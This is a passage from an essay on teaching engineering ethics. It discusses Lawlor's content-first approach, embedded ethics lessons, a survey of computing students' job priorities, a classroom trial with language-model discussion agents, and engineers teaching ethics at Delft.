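### What individual dilemmas leave out

All these methods start with one engineer who has a decision to make. In an article that Lawlor quotes, Josep Basart and Montse Serra complain that this turns engineering ethics into "engineers' ethics". Students imagine lone engineers who must find the right answer in their consciences and then bravely act on it. But employers, regulators and professional bodies have usually decided a great deal before the engineer gets involved.

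Lawlor agrees with Basart and Serra that courses rely too much on cases about a lone engineer, but thinks they go too far in wanting to abandon such cases. His main example is the British engineering profession. According to Davis, a strong profession helps its members refuse an employer, because they can say that any other engineer would refuse as well. A 2016 report by John Uff estimated that fewer than 15 percent of engineers in Britain were registered, and there were few limits on the work the others could do. A manager whose engineer refused to stay quiet about a valve could therefore expect most possible replacements to be unregistered. Some of those would refuse too, but they would have no registration to lose by staying quiet.

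The following year, a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. Judith Hackitt's official review of building safety found no formal process for ensuring that people who worked on high-risk residential buildings had the necessary skills. A class could spend an hour on what one engineer at Grenfell should have said and never discuss why the rules allowed unqualified people to do the work.

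Lawlor also argues that some ethical failures are failures of knowledge. The Statement of Ethical Principles for British engineers included a duty to minimize harm to future generations but did not mention climate change. An engineer who believed that carbon emissions were harmless could agree with the whole statement without changing how they worked. That engineer needs to learn climate science rather than discuss another ethical dilemma.

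Lawlor therefore recommends what he calls content-centric pluralism. Students read good articles, attend lectures that explain and extend them, discuss the arguments, and then write an essay or give a presentation. The content can come from history, law, economics or science as well as philosophy. They might study why engineers in Britain resisted stronger regulation, or how Thomas Wakley, who founded *The Lancet*, attacked nepotism among London's doctors in the 1800s. Lawlor hopes a few students will later reform their own profession.

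Lawlor's case for lectures is weaker than his case for content. He cites research in favor of Direct Instruction, but that name usually refers to a scripted program in which schoolchildren answer the teacher aloud many times in a lesson, so the research tells us little about university lectures. He also says that other subjects use lectures and reading, so critics must explain why engineering ethics is different. They could answer that a course meant to prepare students for awkward conversations should let them practice such conversations. In the research integrity analysis, practical courses, such as those with role play, also did better on judgment than plain discussion. That finding supports Lawlor's doubts about ordinary case discussions more than it supports his case for lectures.

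Teachers also risk preaching about institutions. Compulsory registration might protect the public, but it might also keep out capable people and let engineers charge more, as the old ban on price competition did. By Hand's standard, a teacher should give both sides. Lawlor suggests some good open questions to start with, such as whether a profession should protect the public from the industries that employ its members.

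### Ethics inside technical courses

Some universities teach ethics within courses that students already take. In Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program, philosophers and computer scientists design short lessons together, usually for a single class. Dougherty proposes a way to do this even in a very abstract subject, the theory of computation. After students prove Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way, the lecturer could spend 15 minutes asking which companies advertise something that the theorem rules out, such as a tool that never makes a mistake about whether software is safe. Dougherty hasn't tested this proposal on a class.

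Diane Horton and colleagues tested similar lessons in two studies, summarized in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026). They asked first-year computing students about their interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with it. Scores rose after one ethics module in a technical course, but adding more modules in the same semester did not raise confidence further. Scores fell between semesters, and a later module restored them. If these results hold elsewhere, a department with three hours to spare should spread them over three semesters.

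But students can gain interest and confidence without gaining good judgment. At Harvard, 85 percent of students said the ethics lecture had made them more interested in the issues, but that figure doesn't measure what they learned. In another study that Abdalla and colleagues describe, students in a computing ethics course decided what to do in imaginary situations, such as whether to deliver software that might have bugs in order to meet a deadline. Few of them mentioned any of the ethical theories they had learned about.

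### What computing students look for in a job

Abdalla and colleagues wanted to know what students do when a decision affects them personally. They surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about looking for work, which is often the first serious ethical choice of a career. They first asked where respondents had applied and what mattered to them in a job, then whether they would mind their work serving purposes such as war or surveillance. If respondents objected to a practice but had applied to a company involved in it, the researchers pointed this out and asked them to explain.

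Pay had the best average rank, 2.31, followed by professional development, work-life balance, location and workplace culture. Ethical concerns ranked last of the listed factors, at 5.01. Among those who had applied to a company involved in something that concerned them, only 55 percent said that learning about the conflict made them less likely to apply. Some thought the company would hire someone else anyway, and some blamed managers or legislators. Many were worried about finding work, including one who would take an internship "from Satan if it means I don't go homeless".

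Nearly all these students' universities taught some ethics, so the results are discouraging. They don't show that the teaching failed, though, because the study had no comparison group. The rankings are also hard to interpret. A student who ruled out arms manufacturers on ethical grounds and then chose among the remaining employers by pay could honestly rank pay first.

Abdalla and colleagues also looked at ethics syllabi from the universities with the most respondents. These covered professional conduct and responsibility to society, and several discussed past scandals or how regulation affects companies. But only one explicitly treated students as future workers with moral responsibilities. A teacher could easily fill this gap by giving students two invented job offers, one of them paying $30,000 a year more but from a company they object to, and asking what they would want to know before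 answering. This exercise is better than most dilemmas because many students will face a similar choice within a year or two.

### Discussing ethics with software agents

Role play seems to help, but a teacher with 100 students can't moderate 20 discussions at once. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) used language models to help run the discussions. They put 45 science and engineering undergraduates into groups of three and added three software agents and an automated moderator to each group. One agent argued from care ethics, one from deontology and one from practical feasibility.

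The students pretended to be designing a contact lens that records everything its wearer sees. They listed the people it would affect and wrote imaginary product reviews from those people's points of view. They then used the reviews to identify problems and suggest solutions. The discussion took about an hour.

Afterwards, students rated themselves much higher on noticing ethical issues (an effect size of 1.43) and on reasoning about consequences (1.28). These effects are about three times the average for sensitivity in the research integrity analysis. The questionnaire is probably part of the reason. One item asked students whether they were aware that a product could unintentionally disadvantage some groups, and anyone would agree more strongly after an hour on the subject. The study also had no comparison group, so three students with a good worksheet might have gained just as much.

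The students' comments are more useful. Students found it easier to be frank with an agent than with a classmate because they couldn't hurt an agent's feelings. One kept wondering whether a solution would satisfy the care ethics agent, which is roughly the question Hare wanted people to ask about everyone affected. But the agents agreed with nearly everything, and rarely objected unless a student said something outrageous, such as that engineers needn't care about ethics. Students rated the agents below their classmates for contribution, range of ideas and influence.

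The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models might produce better arguments. A teacher could also give an agent a role that requires disagreement, such as the heater company's manager who keeps finding reasons to delay the letter. This would give students the practice they missed in this trial.

When the researchers told the model only to take a deontological perspective, it often produced vague or complicated language. Lawlor described a similar problem with short lectures on Kant. The model did better when the researchers described a particular person with a background, a way of writing and a list of values. Teachers could try the same remedy by asking students to argue as a particular tenant or inspector instead of as a deontologist.

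### One module, five ways

Suppose an engineering department sets aside ten hours for ethics. The table shows how supporters of each main approach might use them. Each approach could also support other plans.

| Approach | Introducing ideas | Working on problems | Final task (2 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning as a method | 2 hours on Hare's test, including whether other people's interests must count | 6 hours on the port official, Jay's catalysts and the factory sensors | Defend a conclusion about the heater valve |
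| Several theories | 3 hours on cases that divide the class, then utilitarianism and respect for persons | 5 hours applying both theories to Duchane's case and the refrigerants | Explain why the theories disagree about the valve |
| No theories | 2 hours on Davis's tests and a few moral terms | 6 hours on one issue at a time, using comparisons such as the used-car dealer | Propose an option for the valve and test it |
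| Shared morality | 3 hours on Gert's rules, his two steps and the professional code | 5 hours on clear violations, then on conflicts between safety and confidentiality | Justify keeping or breaking the company's confidence about the valve |
| Content first (Lawlor) | 5 hours of lectures on registration, regulation and Grenfell, with reading | 3 hours discussing the reading | Argue for or against a law that would make the company report the fault |

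The proposals differ less in their timetables than in how their teachers would respond to students. Suppose a student writes that the company must recall the heaters because the owners have a right to know about the fault. Cole would ask whether the student would still say so if they were a worker who might lose their job over the $40 million. Harris would want to know how a utilitarian would answer. Von Kriegstein might point out that a right to know supports sending the owners a letter just as well as it supports a recall. Gert would ask which moral rule the company's silence breaks, and Lawlor would ask why the law left the decision to the company.

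Only von Kriegstein's comment corrects a mistake in the student's argument, and any careful engineer could have made that comment. The others raise new questions, some of which take more preparation to answer. A teacher answering for the utilitarian has to know that a sensible utilitarian would count lost trust and look for cheaper ways to save lives. A teacher answering Lawlor's question has to know how the government regulates gas appliances, which an engineer is more likely to know than a philosopher.

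### What an engineer can teach

Delft University of Technology has tried having engineers teach ethics. Its philosophers had taught separate ethics courses for two decades, with theories in lectures and cases in tutorials. *How to Teach Engineering Ethics?* (van Grunsven, Marin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the philosophers then began working with civil engineering lecturers to put ethics exercises into ordinary bachelor's courses. In a hydrology class, for example, each student takes the side of one group affected by a large dam, works out what that group values, and defends it in a debate. The philosophers found that the courses already contained many ethical questions that nobody had labeled as ethics.

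Most of the lecturers knew little ethical theory, so the exercises relied on students' moral intuitions. This worked well enough to get a good review from the accreditors. But van Grunsven and colleagues had trouble making the exercises more advanced from year to year, and many students told them they wanted more theory. They were considering short online lectures by philosophers, which would let the lecturers keep to what they know. That seems sensible, particularly for the theories, since Davis complained that non-specialists teach them badly.

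An engineer without philosophical training could use Whitbeck's scenarios, line-drawing, a professional code or Davis's tests after an afternoon's preparation. Engineering experience is an advantage with some of these, because experienced practitioners know what information is missing from a case, whom a young engineer could ask, and what usually happens next. Whitbeck warns them against choosing their most dramatic stories, because students are more likely to meet ordinary problems. She also warns against reasoning as if someone should have prevented a famous accident whatever it took. British teachers can find activities for each required outcome in the Engineering Professors Council's *Engineering Ethics Explorer*. For one sample outcome, students apply a code to situations involving engineers, their clients and the public.

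Two parts of teaching ethics are harder for engineers to do without help: answering a student who says it's all a matter of opinion, and grading. An engineer can reply that some options for the valve are worse than others on everybody's view. That is true and usually enough to continue the class, but a persistent student will want more. In grading, engineers are used to marking answers as right or wrong, and may reward students for agreeing with them.

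A lecturer in heat transfer could cover both in one hour using the faulty valve. Students would get test results for 50 valves and estimate how often one sticks, an ordinary engineering exercise that leaves them rightly unsure of the answer. They would then list at least four things the company could do and check each against Davis's tests. Next, they would spend ten minutes in pairs, one playing the engineer and the other a manager who wants to wait for more data. Each student would then write the manager half a page recommending one option. The lecturer would give marks for using the test results correctly, noticing who could get hurt, considering a serious alternative, and answering the manager's best objection. A student who recommended waiting could do as well as one who recommended a recall, as long as the half page explained what the owners should be told in the meantime.
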